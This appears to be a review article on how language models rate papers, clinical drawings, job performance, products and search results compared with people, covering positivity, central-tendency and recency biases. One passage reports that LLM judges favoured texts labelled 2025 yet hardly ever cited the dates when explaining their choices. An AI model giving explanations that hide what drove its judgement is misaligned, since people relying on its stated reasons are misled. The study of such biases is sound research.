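The average gap over all six recipes is zero. But a food magazine would conclude that the model's ratings were half a point too high if it tested only the first three, perhaps to see whether the model could identify failures, and half a point too low if it tested only the last three.

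The regression described earlier does not solve this problem, because its positivity term, a, is the gap at the average human rating of whatever items the study used. For the first three recipes a is +0.5, and for the last three it is −0.5. It is better to check items that people rated near the middle of the scale, where a pull towards the middle has no effect.

*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) found a clear case of central tendency in medical scoring. In the Clock Drawing Test, a patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven, and an examiner scores the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). Low scores can be a sign of dementia. The study used 97 drawings that people had scored 0 and 100 drawings for each of the other scores. GPT-5 gave 57 of the 97 drawings a 1 instead of a 0. Of the 100 drawings that people had scored 5, it gave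 60 a 4 and only 22 a 5. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet also avoided the ends of the scale.

Errors in the human scores could produce a similar pattern, but they are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The group's image classifier, which was trained on human scores, erred towards the middle in 25.6% of cases, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5. Giving GPT-5 thirty scored examples raised its accuracy on the best drawings from 22% to 52%, but on the worst only from 35% to 41%. Removing the medical vocabulary from the prompt did not help, and accuracy on the best drawings fell to 5%.

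Every score was about equally common in this test, so errors at the two ends of the scale largely offset each other. The same model's ratings would be too high on average in a clinic where most patients are badly impaired, and too low among healthy pensioners.

### Can it explain the high ratings of papers?

A pull towards the middle of the scale can raise a low average only as far as the midpoint. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the human average was 5.13 and the midpoint was 5.5, so the pull could add at most 0.37 points. The simulated averages exceeded the human average by 0.68 to 1.27 points. The pull could therefore account for at most about half of GUIDE-7B's excess and less than a third of GPT-4o-mini's.

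A pull towards the middle explains even less of what Fichtl and colleagues found. The human average was 4.3, so a pull towards the midpoint of 5 could add at most 0.7 points, but the models were 2.5 to 3.6 points too high. The accepted papers are the better test because people gave them an average of 5.18. A pull towards the middle would have lowered their scores slightly, but GPT-5 gave them 7.29, Qwen3 7.95 and Llama 4 8.00. This pull also doesn't explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro's median for conference talks was 8 when the human median was 6.5.

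However, the score a model favours need not be in the middle of the scale. Llama 4 gave nearly every paper an 8. This is central tendency in the general sense that the scores cluster around one point, but it is also a positivity effect, because human reviewers thought hardly any of the papers deserved an 8. The two descriptions lead to different predictions only for papers that people rate above 8, which Llama 4 will underrate if it simply answers "8".

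GPT-5, by contrast, did distinguish between good and bad papers. Its average rose from 6.41 for rejected papers to 7.29 for accepted ones, while the human average rose from 3.65 to 5.18. A straight line through these two points keeps GPT-5's ratings above the human ratings until both reach about 10, the top of the scale. Two points are weak evidence for a linear trend, but nothing in these data suggests that GPT-5 would underrate even an excellent paper.

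### Expert evaluations of social science

*Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-5 Pro with more generous human raters, experts paid by an organisation called The Unjournal to evaluate working papers in public. GPT-5 Pro received the same guidelines as the experts, and both rated 45 papers, mostly in economics, on a percentile scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5 Pro's overall ratings averaged 80.6, which is 6.4 points higher than the experts' average of 74.2.

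The gap varied between criteria. GPT-5 Pro rated papers 9.6 points higher than the experts did on logic and communication and 4.0 points higher on claims and evidence, but 17.0 points lower on open science, which covers matters such as data sharing. The open-science result is hard to interpret because the ratings that two experts gave the same paper were almost uncorrelated on that criterion (−0.03).

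Klotzbücher and colleagues describe compression towards the centre as the most consistent pattern in their results. Where the experts rated a paper very highly or very harshly, GPT-5 Pro's ratings were usually more moderate. This cannot be a pull towards the scale's midpoint of 50, because that would have brought the average below the experts' 74.2, and GPT-5 Pro's average was higher. If its ratings are pulled towards a particular score, that score must be somewhere around 80.

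Some or all of the compression may come from noise in the expert ratings. *Public Research Evaluation*, a presentation of early results from the project, reports that ratings of 40 papers for claims and evidence had a standard deviation of 16 for the experts and 10 for GPT-5 Pro. In the later results, two experts' ratings on this criterion had a correlation of 0.40, which suggests that only about 40% of the variance in single ratings reflects differences between papers. Without the noise, the experts' standard deviation would be about 16 × √0.40, or 10 points, the same as the model's. If the 16 refers to averages for each paper rather than single ratings, the figure is closer to 12. This is a rough calculation from two slightly different samples, but it leaves little of the compression unexplained.

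Whether simulated ratings were higher or lower than the experts' on average depended on the model. The study's *Appendix A* compares several models on the same 33 papers with the same guidelines. GPT-5 Pro's ratings averaged 5.1 points above the experts', GPT-4o-mini's 0.1 below, Gemini 2.0 Flash's 5.3 below and Claude Opus 4.6's 7.6 below. The negative gaps could come from a pull towards 50. All of these figures are imprecise because there were fewer than two experts per paper on average, but a study that tested only one of these models could have reported a positivity effect or the opposite, depending on which it chose.

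### Ratings of people's performance

Managers are known to rate leniently, so a lenient model may imitate them accurately. The economists Rilke and Sliwka investigated this in three experiments with GPT-5-mini (*When Algorithms Rate Performance*, 2026).

In the first, the model rated the 2024 performance of the chief executives of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, on a scale from 1 (unsatisfactory) to 5 (outstanding). It gave 60.6% of them a 3, 36.8% a 4, 2.2% a 5, 0.4% a 2 and none a 1. No human panel rated the same executives, so a rating gap can't be calculated. But Rilke and Sliwka also show ten sets of real performance ratings from companies. One of them, for 2,540 managers in the United States, is similar, with 64.0% threes and 32.8% fours. The model's average of 3.4 is within the range of the ten sets' averages, which run from about 3.1 to 4.1.

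Rilke and Sliwka then changed the scale so that 5 meant the best fifth of S&P 500 chief executives and 1 the worst fifth. Since the model rated the whole group, a fifth of the ratings should have been 1 and the average should have been 3. The model put only 0.2% in the worst fifth, and the average rose to 3.57. They also had the model rate three or five executives in one prompt. The ratings spread out more, but the average rose again. Even in groups of five, the model put only 0.8% of the executives in the worst fifth.

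In the second experiment, GPT-5-mini wrote 540 applications for three entry-level jobs, each meant to fall in a particular fifth of the quality range. A separate instance of the model, which was not told the intended quality, then rated them. The averages below are derived from the published results and cover both experiments. For the two rows that use fifths, the correct average is 3.0 or very close to it.

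| Items and scale | Rated singly | Rated in groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| Executives, general labels | 3.41 | 3.62 |
| Executives, fifths | 3.57 | 3.68 |
| Applications, general labels | 3.72 | 3.45 |
| Applications, fifths | 3.68 | 3.20 |

Rating in groups reduced leniency for the applications but increased it for the executives. Prescribing a distribution also raised the executives' ratings and hardly changed those of single applications. Rilke and Sliwka suggest that group rating corrects whichever distortion dominates, ratings crowded in the middle of the scale for the executives and leniency for the applications. This is true of the spread of ratings, but the executives' average moved further from the correct value.

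Applications meant to be of middling quality received a 4 in almost nine cases out of ten when rated one at a time on the scale with general labels. Central tendency would have kept them at the midpoint, 3. The ratings could be high because GPT-5-mini wrote better applications than instructed. The experiment cannot rule this out because recruiters did not rate the texts.

Only the third experiment included human raters. The data came from an earlier study in which online workers typed out the text in 100 hard-to-read images, spread over ten pages. A supervisor saw how many of the ten images on one random page a worker had got right, along with the average for all workers, and estimated the percentage the worker got right over the whole task. GPT-5-mini received the same information. For a worker who got four of the ten images right, the fitted rating is 41 for both the supervisors and the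 model.

Supervisors who knew that their rating would determine the worker's bonus rated workers about 10 points higher than other supervisors did. Mentioning the bonus in the model's prompt did not change its ratings. The model's ratings were closer to the workers' true performance than the supervisors' ratings were. However, they were about 10 points too low as a simulation of supervisors' ratings, because they did not reproduce the supervisors' generosity.

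When the model rated these workers on the five-point scale with general labels, it gave 56.5% of them a 3 and the average rating was 3.0, so its ratings showed central tendency but not leniency. On the scale of fifths, its ratings spread almost evenly over the five categories, even though it rated each worker separately. Rilke and Sliwka think it could place individuals correctly because the prompt described how workers performed in general.

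### Counselling sessions

The gap between model and human ratings was also close to zero in *PsychAgent* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which introduces an AI counsellor and compares it with two other AI systems. Two graduate students with training in psychology and Google's Gemini 3 each rated 522 counselling dialogues from 1 to 5 on four aspects, such as ethics and the quality of the intervention. Gemini 3's ratings averaged 0.022 points below one student's and 0.043 below the other's.

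The gap differed between the three systems. Gemini 3 rated dialogues by TheraMind, one of the rival systems, 0.170 points lower than the first student did. It rated Qwen3-Max 0.096 points higher than that student did and PsychAgent almost exactly the same. The second student also rated TheraMind lower than the first did, and Gemini 3 was only 0.076 points below the second student. The 0.170-point gap therefore partly reflects disagreement between the two students.

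A positive bias and a pull towards the middle could have offset each other in the overall average, since the students' ratings averaged about 4. But the pull should also have brought the three systems closer together in Gemini 3's ratings, and it did not. Gemini 3 rated the best and worst systems 0.73 points apart, against 0.55 and 0.72 for the students. The rating instructions, which made 3 the default, required explicit evidence for a 4 or 5 and called for sparing use of 5, may have helped. Their effect can't be measured without a comparison under looser instructions.

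### Sign and size

The table below shows the studies' ratings converted to a common scale from 0 to 100. The image typing figures are for a worker who got four out of ten images right.

| Items | Models | Human average | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 papers | GPT-4o-mini, QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | +10 to +14 |
| ICLR 2026 papers | GPT-5 | 43 | +25 |
| ICLR 2026 papers | Llama 4, Qwen3 | 43 | +36 |
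| Social-science papers | GPT-5 Pro, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6 | 74 | −8 to +6 |
| Counselling dialogues | Gemini 3 | 75 | −1 |
| Image typing, no bonus | GPT-5-mini | 41 | 0 |
| Image typing, bonus | GPT-5-mini | 51 | −10 |

The large positive gaps between model and human ratings all come from machine-learning papers, which human reviewers rated harshly. Where people gave about three quarters of the available marks, the gaps were small or negative. The consumer surveys by Maier and colleagues fit this pattern, since people rated the products highly and GPT-4o's direct ratings were too low. The models' average ratings for papers and counselling dialogues vary less between fields than the human averages do. Models may default to a respectable mark and adjust it too little to each field's standards, but this is only a conjecture because the studies differ in many other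 ways. The image-typing task is an exception, probably because its ratings had an objective meaning.

A model's maker is a poor predictor of whether the model will rate content higher or lower than people do. Gemini 3.1 Pro overrated conference papers, while Gemini 2.0 Flash underrated social science. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a score of 3 or less to 72% of the clock drawings that people had scored 4 or 5. The bias of a single model can also vary between tests. GPT-4o-mini overrated conference papers in one test, rejected nearly all of them in another, and matched the experts' average on social science. Among the models of early 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly overrated papers, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did not.

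Evidence from models with personas is more limited. In *AI as Respondent*, Peng, Aassve and Cavalli gave GPT-4, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek the demographic profiles of real survey participants in China and the United States and asked the models to rate descriptions of families. The variance of the models' ratings was 1.1 to 2.1, compared with 2.4 to 2.6 for people. The models also gave too much weight to harmony within the family and respect in the community, which Peng and colleagues call "normative inflation". This differs from a positivity effect because extra weight on harmony raises the ratings of harmonious families but can lower those of families that quarrel.

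## Does the over-rating depend on how the question is asked?

The answer format, the method of converting words into numbers and whether the model is given a persona can all change how much models over-rate, and sometimes lead them to under-rate instead. The most detailed evidence comes from consumer surveys by Maier and colleagues, who asked the same models about the same personal-care products in several ways. The human average was 4.0 out of 5.

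### Three ways to get a number

Besides direct ratings, Maier and colleagues tested two text-first methods, in which the model answers "How likely are you to purchase the product?" in a sentence or two. The methods differ in how they turn that answer into a number.

In the first, a new instance of the same model reads the answer and picks a digit. Its prompt assigns it the role of an expert on rating scales and includes example statements for each rating.

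The second, semantic similarity rating, does not ask a language model for a number at all. It uses an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Maier and colleagues wrote five anchor statements, one for each point on the scale, ranging from an unlikely purchase to a likely one. They then calculated how similar the model's answer was to each anchor. If γ(r) is the similarity to the anchor for rating r, and γmin is the lowest of the five similarities, the probability of rating r is

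p(r) = (γ(r) − γmin) / Σ (γ(k) − γmin),

with the sum running over all five anchors k.

In an invented example, a synthetic shopper answers, "I'd probably try it, the price is fine." The answer's similarities to the anchor statements for ratings 1 to 5 are 0.50, 0.52, 0.56, 0.68 and 0.64. Subtracting the lowest, 0.50, leaves 0, 0.02, 0.06, 0.18 and 0.14. Dividing these by their sum, 0.40, gives probabilities of 0%, 5%, 15%, 45% and 35%, and a mean rating of 4.1. Without the subtraction, the five probabilities would be almost equal, because even statements with opposite meanings have similar embeddings when they share a subject. Maier and colleagues wrote six sets of anchors and averaged the results.

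This arithmetic keeps ratings away from the ends of the scale. An answer can score 5 only if its similarities to the other four anchors are exactly equal, which almost never happens. Even a very enthusiastic answer usually scores around 4.

### Direct ratings of the products were too low

The table shows the results for synthetic respondents who had full personas and saw the products' original slides.

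| Model and method | Mean rating | Distribution similarity | Correlation attainment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct | 2.96 | 0.26 | 81.7% |
| GPT-4o, second call | 3.67 | 0.72 | 84.7% |
| GPT-4o, semantic similarity | 3.77 | 0.88 | 90.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, direct | 3.17 | 0.39 | 80.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, second call | 3.33 | 0.59 | 92.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, semantic similarity | 3.51 | 0.80 | 90.6% |

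Distribution similarity compares the shares of human and synthetic ratings at or below each point on the scale. It is 1 minus the largest difference between those shares, so a similarity of 0.26 means the largest difference is 74 percentage points. Correlation attainment, explained earlier, measures how well the synthetic means track the differences between products.

All six averages are below the human 4.0. The direct ratings are the furthest below it because Gemini, like GPT-4o, usually answered "3". Letting the models answer in words removed most of this tendency to choose the midpoint and raised the averages by 0.2 to 0.8 points.

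Maier and colleagues also tried to fix the direct ratings by changing the instructions to get the models to use the upper end of the scale. This raised the average and made the distributions slightly more realistic, but the models ranked the products less accurately, so the change would not help a company decide which product to launch.

The text-first methods' advantage over direct ratings is less secure for ranking products than for reproducing the distribution. When GPT-4o received a written description instead of the slide, its direct ratings reached an attainment of 89.6%, compared with 82.5% for semantic similarity and 69.2% for the second call. With Gemini, the text-first methods stayed ahead, at about 73% against 67.5% for direct ratings.

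### The right average with little information

Removing the personas raised the average ratings in every comparison.

| Model and material | Conversion | Mean, with and without persona | Attainment, with and without persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, slide | Semantic similarity | 3.51 → 3.94 | 90.6% → 15.5% |
| Gemini, slide | Second call | 3.33 → 4.25 | 92.1% → 64.3% |
| Gemini, text | Semantic similarity | 3.52 → 3.90 | 73.0% → 57.4% |
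| Gemini, text | Second call | 3.57 → 4.26 | 73.5% → 58.0% |
| GPT-4o, text | Semantic similarity | 3.63 → 3.92 | 82.5% → 47.4% |
| GPT-4o, text | Second call | 3.39 → 4.61 | 69.2% → 41.2% |

With semantic similarity rating, the averages without personas almost match the human 4.0. The distributions are also closer to the human ones than any that the models produced with personas, with a similarity of 0.91 for both models. But attainment fell sharply. Maier and colleagues emphasise a fall from 92% to 50% for Gemini, using the best of the six anchor sets. Averaged over all six sets, attainment was only 15.5%. A company without human data could not know which set works best, so the average is more relevant to it.

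A panel can therefore have the right average while revealing very little about which products people prefer. Suppose people rate a shampoo 4.2 and a toothpaste 3.8. A panel that gives both 4.0 has no error on average, but it is useless for choosing between them.

Without personas, the second call's ratings of the answers are 0.25 to 0.61 points above the human average, a clear positivity effect. Semantic similarity converts the same answers into averages slightly below 4.0. This conversion pulls enthusiastic answers back towards 4, which may partly explain the match with the human average. It also seems to lose information, since attainment was 15.5% with semantic similarity and 64.3% when the second call rated the same answers.

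Money seems to be one reason personas lower the ratings. People who reported budget problems were less keen to buy, and the models reproduced this difference. GPT-4o reacted especially strongly to an income description that included the words "in danger". Synthetic shoppers also complained that products were too expensive or too fancy for them. A persona gives the model a reason to decline that applies to some products more than others, which could also explain the better ranking.

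Part of the improvement may come from matching the participants' demographics. Each synthetic panel had the same ages and incomes as the people who rated one product. If those people were poorer than other participants, both the human and the synthetic ratings would tend to be lower, even if the model ignored the product. Dropping the personas would remove this shared influence and lower the correlation.

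One of the study's comparisons limits how much this can explain. The researchers trained a conventional statistical model on half of the surveys, using only the participants' demographics and each product's category, price tier and source. On the other half, it reached an attainment of 65%, against 88% for GPT-4o with semantic similarity. These coarse facts are therefore quite predictive, but GPT-4o evidently used something more. Showing every product to the same synthetic panel would reveal how much of the ranking depends on copying the participants.

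### A model rating written answers

Converting words to numbers can introduce its own bias. In *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, Vera Pichardo (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write 345 survey answers in various styles, such as blunt or hedging, each meant to express a particular rating from 1 to 5. The same model then rated the answers without being told the intended ratings.

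Claude's ratings were 0.23 points too low on average. Claude did not favour its own writing, and GPT-4o also rated the same answers too low, by 0.15 points, so most of the error does not come from a model marking its own work. The error was largest for answers meant to be a 2, which Claude rated 0.66 points too low, and was close to zero at the ends of the scale.

"Too low" here means lower than the intended rating, not lower than a human rating, so Claude may have written answers that were more negative than intended. Semantic similarity ratings of the same answers were 0.08 points too high on average, which is some evidence against this, but their errors varied about four times as much. A separate test with 69 human-written answers gives stronger evidence. Claude assigned the expected rating to 60 of them, and eight of its nine errors were one point too low. Semantic similarity ratings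 matched the expected rating for only 45 or 46.

For consumer products, the second call gave lower averages than semantic similarity for the slides with personas but higher averages without them. A small downward lean cannot explain this reversal. A difference in spread fits better, since GPT-4o's product averages had a standard deviation of 0.55 with the second call and 0.31 with semantic similarity. The second call rates lukewarm answers lower and enthusiastic ones higher, so which method gives the higher average depends on what the model wrote.

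### Yes-or-no questions

Replacing a scale with a yes-or-no question can make models more negative. In *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025) gave five models the profiles of American survey participants and 210 statements about values, such as "Abortion should be a legal option." On a scale from 0 to 10, 74.5% of the ratings were on the supportive side. When the models had to answer yes or no, support fell to 60.7%.

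A dislike of the word "yes" did not fully explain the gap between ratings and yes/no answers. The researchers also had the models answer with the digits 1 and 0, and support was 65.7% when 1 meant support and 58.7% when 0 did. Lukewarm ratings may contribute to the gap, since a 6 out of 10 counts as support but a model may answer "no" when it has to choose.

The second experiment used 213 news headlines that eight people had rated from very negative to very positive. The models placed 39.9% of the headlines on the positive side of a six-point scale. When they instead chose between two neutral letters standing for "positive" and "negative", the share fell to 24.6%. Compared with the human ratings, the models' scale ratings had no significant bias, although the estimate was imprecise. Their two-way answers were significantly too negative.

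The wording of the question mattered even more. The models classified 23.2% of headlines as positive when Lu and colleagues asked whether each headline was positive, but 59.3% when they asked whether it was negative, because the models often answered "no" to both questions. A researcher could therefore find a strongly negative or a strongly positive bias in the same models with the same headlines.

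People may react to the format in the opposite way. Lu and colleagues cite a survey of Honduran households in which respondents were 13% more likely to say yes to a yes-or-no question than on a scale. If that holds elsewhere, a synthetic panel that matches people on a scale would be too negative on a yes-or-no version of the same question, even if the model's answers did not change.

### More detailed personas

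If a short persona improves the ranking of products but lowers their ratings too far, a longer one might correct the ratings. The survey platform Prolific tested this with 996 Americans who answered questions on politics and consumer topics and were interviewed by an AI, according to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*. The researchers simulated the survey with three levels of information about the participants: none, demographic personas, and demographics plus the full interview transcripts.

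Simulating each person from a demographic persona produced roughly three times as much error in the distribution of answers as asking the model once for the overall distribution. The personas tended to give their group's stereotypical answer. Adding the transcripts halved the loss of variety, but the simulation still did worse than the single request with no personal information.

Changing the form of the answer helped more. When each persona gave a probability for every possible answer instead of choosing one, the error fell by 35% to 48%. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) uses the same technique, averaging the probabilities from 30 personas per group. The lower error is consistent with the earlier finding that a model can describe a spread of opinion that its separate answers fail to reproduce.

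Telling a model to vary its answers seems to achieve less. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, an instruction to be diverse reduced the distance between synthetic and human answers within each political party by about a fifth for a Qwen model and a quarter for a Gemma model. For a second human sample, the distance would have been almost zero. No method in Prolific's study matched a second human sample either.

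Prolific makes its money from human participants and Maier's group has an interest in synthetic ones, but both found that demographic personas made the overall distribution of answers less accurate. Both also found that a method can do poorly at one task and well at another. For example, Prolific's worst method for reproducing the distribution was among the best at identifying the most popular answer.

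Distributional error has no direction, however. It can come from ratings that are too high, too low or merely too uniform, so Prolific's figures do not reveal whether transcripts would reduce over-rating in particular. Evidence on predicting individuals is mixed as well. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) describes earlier work in which personas built from two-hour interviews predicted people's survey answers better than demographics did. It also describes an experiment on marketing ratings in which interviews that adapted to the participant's answers were no more useful than a fixed questionnaire. Survey companies are testing such additions too, for example in Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*

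### Telling the model to be strict or lenient

A more direct approach is to tell the model how generous to be. Furukawa (2025), in *Manipulating Evaluation Bias in Reasoning LLMs for Idea Evaluation*, did this with GPT-5 and 30 ideas for making landline telephones popular again. Thirty Japanese participants and the model rated each idea from 1 to 7 for novelty, relevance, specificity and workability. For each criterion, the prompt described one of seven rating tendencies, from "very strictly" to "very leniently". Furukawa ran each of the 2,401 (7⁴) combinations ten times.

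GPT-5's ratings rose on all four criteria as the instructions asked for more leniency, although not in even steps. For workability, asking it to rate "somewhat leniently" had no significant effect compared with the neutral instruction, which asked for fair and unbiased ratings.

With the neutral instruction, GPT-5's ratings needed little correction. Converted back into points, its averages were about 0.06 lower than the human average for novelty, 0.03 lower for relevance, 0.03 higher for specificity and 0.09 higher for workability. The same model had overrated conference papers by 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The tasks differ in too many ways to identify the cause, but GPT-5 evidently does not overrate everything.

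Furukawa then estimated how strict each participant was on each criterion and gave GPT-5 corresponding instructions. The average correlation with individual participants' ratings rose from 0.26 to 0.39, and the average error fell from 0.85 to 0.73 points. The improvement was modest and relied on the participants' own ratings of the same ideas. Without human ratings, a researcher can make the model more lenient but does not know how lenient it should be.

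The attempt to push the consumer ratings upwards also showed that a better average does not guarantee a better ranking. Prescribing a distribution was no more reliable in Rilke and Sliwka's experiments.

### Is over-rating only an artefact?

Maier and colleagues conclude that over-positivity, skewed distributions and clustering in the middle of the scale result from how researchers ask for the ratings, not from inherent limitations of language models. Their evidence is strong for the clustering in the middle. The same models rated the same products for the same personas, and most of the threes disappeared once the models could answer in words.

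The evidence on over-positivity is much weaker. The direct ratings were about a point too low, so the new method had no over-positivity to correct. Over-positivity did appear when the researchers removed the personas and used a second call for the conversion, but those ratings were also text-first. Adding personas lowered the averages, and all of them ended up below the human level.

Asking models to answer in words does not in itself prevent over-rating. Liu and colleagues also converted written reviews of research papers into ratings, and the general-purpose models still rated the papers about a point too high.

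The consumer study also needs confirmation from people with no stake in the method. Seven of its nine authors work for the consultancy PyMC Labs and two for Colgate-Palmolive, and the two companies developed semantic similarity rating together, according to *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026). The researchers adjusted the anchor statements by hand to suit the same 57 surveys they report results on. They also tried several models and chose the two that gave the most consistent responses. Both choices could make the method look better than it would on new data. The researchers published their code, so others can test the method.

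All the products came from one company's personal-care range, and all the participants were Americans. Maier and colleagues suspect that the method succeeded because the models had learned from many online discussions and reviews of such products. They warn against relying on it where such material is scarce. They tested one other question, about how relevant the product was to the participant, but with the same products and participants. On that question, Gemini's attainment was 82% with semantic similarity and 91% with the second call.

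Vera Pichardo's tests cover other kinds of question, but they compare the ratings with intended ratings, not with a human survey. Semantic similarity matched the intended rating for 88% of human-written answers about buying a product, 90% of those about satisfaction, 44% of those about trust and 33% of those about importance. Each percentage is based on eight to ten answers. In a pilot with 17 answers, replacing formal anchors such as "I am very dissatisfied" with everyday descriptions of a bad experience raised the share of exact matches from 53% to 82%. A researcher who wants to use the method for essays or ideas would first have to write new anchors and check them against human ratings.

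## Do simulated respondents favour recent topics?

Direct evidence from simulated surveys is scarce. A proper test would have people and synthetic respondents rate items on older and newer subjects at the same time, and no published simulation seems to have done this. In the closest experiment, language models ranked search results to which invented publication dates had been added, and they moved newer-looking passages up the list. However, the design would have produced much the same result if the dates had only caused random changes, and a passage with a recent date isn't necessarily about a topical subject.

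### Invented dates on search results

Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, studied reranking, in which a language model improves the order of results from a simple keyword search. They took 53 queries from one standard test collection and 76 from another. For each query, seven models first ranked 100 passages by relevance. The researchers then put a publication date in front of every passage, starting with 1 January 2025 for the last-placed passage and going back one year per place to 1 January 1926 for the first. Each model then ranked the dated list. A model that ranked only by recency would have reversed the order.

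A second experiment used pairs of passages that human assessors had judged equally relevant to a query. Four of the models first chose the more relevant passage in each pair, with no dates shown. Fang and colleagues then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other 2025, and asked the models to choose again.

| Model | Rise in mean year of top ten | Average places moved | Choices reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
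| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.2 and 3.0 | 3.6 and 3.8 | – |
| GPT-4 | 1.3 and 1.9 | 2.1 and 2.3 | – |
| GPT-4o | 1.3 and 1.4 | 1.8 and 2.0 | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.9 and 4.8 | 5.0 and 5.3 | 25% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.8 and 2.2 | 2.6 and 2.4 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.0 and 2.8 | 3.5 and 3.7 | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.8 and 1.5 | 1.9 and 2.3 | 9% |

Cells with two figures show one for each test collection. With every model, the top ten became newer by 0.8 to 4.8 years, and the last ten became older. Fang and colleagues conclude that all seven models have a recency bias, which is weaker in the larger ones.

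### Random changes would look the same

In the first experiment, a passage's year is simply 1925 plus its rank in the first run. The ranks 1 to 10 average 5.5, so

rise in mean year = mean first-run rank of the new top ten − 5.5.

No ten passages can have an average rank below 5.5, so the mean year of the top ten can't fall. Any passage that enters the top ten from below raises that mean, whatever caused the move. If one passage climbs from rank 58 and replaces the one at rank 10, the mean rises by 4.8 years, as much as the largest rise in the table. A random order would raise it by 45 years on average, and a reversed order by 90.

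The second run would probably have reordered some passages even without dates, because it started from the model's own ranking, while the first started from the keyword search order. The models worked through the list ten passages at a time, so a different starting order led to different comparisons. A second run without dates would have shown how much the rankings change anyway, but the study does not include one. The models whose passages moved most also tended to have the largest rises in mean year. Either random instability or a real preference for newer dates would produce this pattern.

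Fang and colleagues point out that the mean year of the passages in places 11 to 20 also rose in every case, although it could have fallen. This is weaker support than it seems, because passages can enter these places from 80 lower ranks but only 10 higher ones, and a random order would raise the mean year by 35 years.

The experiment with pairs has a similar flaw. The initially chosen passage always received the old date, so every changed answer counted as a preference for the newer one. Choices between equally relevant passages are often close, and almost any added text might change some of them. But this does not easily explain why, on one query, Llama 3 70B reversed 81% of its choices between highly relevant passages, since choosing at random would have reversed only about half.

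The most useful control would have been to swap the dates, giving the chosen passage 2025 and the other one 1980. A preference for newer passages could not explain reversals in that test. If a model reversed 25% of its choices in the original test and 20% with the dates swapped, at most 5 of the original 25 points would be due to a preference for the newer date. Giving both passages the same date would show whether the presence of dates alone changes the answers. Adding a neutral prefix, such as a document number, would show whether any added text changes them.

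The study also did not test how people react to the dates. People searching the web may prefer newer pages too, so even with all the controls in place, it would be unclear whether the models favour new pages more than people do.

### Labels swapped in both directions

All seven models date from 2024 or earlier. Later experiments have tested other models and supplied the most important control.

In *The Silent Judge* (2025), Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah had LLM judges choose the better text in 100 pairs of forum answers to the same question and 100 pairs of short stories. They told the judges that one text in each pair was from 2025 and the other from 1950, then repeated the comparison with the dates swapped. Random changes in the judges' choices should cancel out between the two directions.

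GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72% of the pairs when that answer was labelled 2025 and in 42% when it was labelled 1950. Averaged over both arrangements, it chose the answer labelled 2025 in 65% of cases, compared with 50% for a judge that ignores the labels. It chose the story labelled 2025 in 58% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the text labelled 2025 in 58% of cases for answers and 52% for stories, though the 52% could easily be due to chance.

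The same group extended the test to six models in *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026). All six favoured stories labelled 2025. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose them in about 55% of cases and Claude 3 Haiku in more than 85%. When asked to explain their choices of story, the models hardly ever mentioned the dates, so a researcher who read only the explanations would have missed the effect.

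These results are better evidence than the search experiment that the models prefer recent labels. They do not show whether the models favour new texts or penalise old ones, because no pair had the same label on both texts. A gap of 75 years is also extreme. A scientific explanation from 1950 may well be out of date, so a careful human reader might prefer the newer one too. This reason does not apply to short stories, but without human raters, we do not know how large the bias is compared with people's.

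In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in a task with correct answers. They gave models an older and a newer version of a Wikipedia page and asked a question about a particular day. In one example, they asked which team the ice hockey player Jordan Harris played for on 16 July 2025. The older version named the Columbus Blue Jackets, and the newer one, from 8 July, named the Boston Bruins. Each version also had a collection date, which records when someone downloaded it and does not affect the correct answer.

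In one arrangement, the older version had the collection date 16 July and the newer one 17 July. In the other, the dates were swapped. Over 595 pages, five open-weight models scored 38 to 51 percentage points lower in the first arrangement, although a model that favours the latest date should do better there. They tended to follow the version whose collection date matched the day in the question, 16 July. They did so again when the researchers used the day before instead of the day after. When both dates were months later, swapping them made little difference.

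An apparent preference for the newest date may therefore be a preference for the date closest to the time being asked about. The other label experiments cannot distinguish between the two, because their newest date was also the closest to the present. The difference would matter in a simulated survey set in the past, where a synthetic respondent answering as of 2017 might favour items dated 2017 over items dated 2025.

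Oh and colleagues also tested two leading models of autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 128 other Wikipedia pages. Swapping the dates changed the models' share of correct answers by at most 2.3 percentage points, which could be chance. Dates may still influence their ratings of essays or products, since choosing the right hockey team is a different task. But this result is a reason not to assume that the strong label effects in models from 2024 and 2025 still exist in current ones.

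### A recent date is not a recent subject

Suppose a magazine asks simulated readers to rate some articles. A profile of Cleopatra may carry today's date, but its subject is old. An article about a widely discussed trade dispute has a topical subject, even if it is undated. A report on a newly found letter by Cleopatra contains new information about an old subject.

Simulated surveys about topics mainly involve cases like the trade dispute. Label experiments provide little evidence about these cases because both texts in a pair have the same subject. If GPT-4o favoured answers about artificial intelligence, both answers to a question about it would benefit equally, and the preference would cancel out. A label is also an explicit hint that one text may be out of date, and most essays and product ideas in a survey carry no such hint. A preference for topical subjects would have to come from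 the content, perhaps because the model was trained on a lot of enthusiastic writing about them. A model could have this preference without being influenced by labels, or the reverse.

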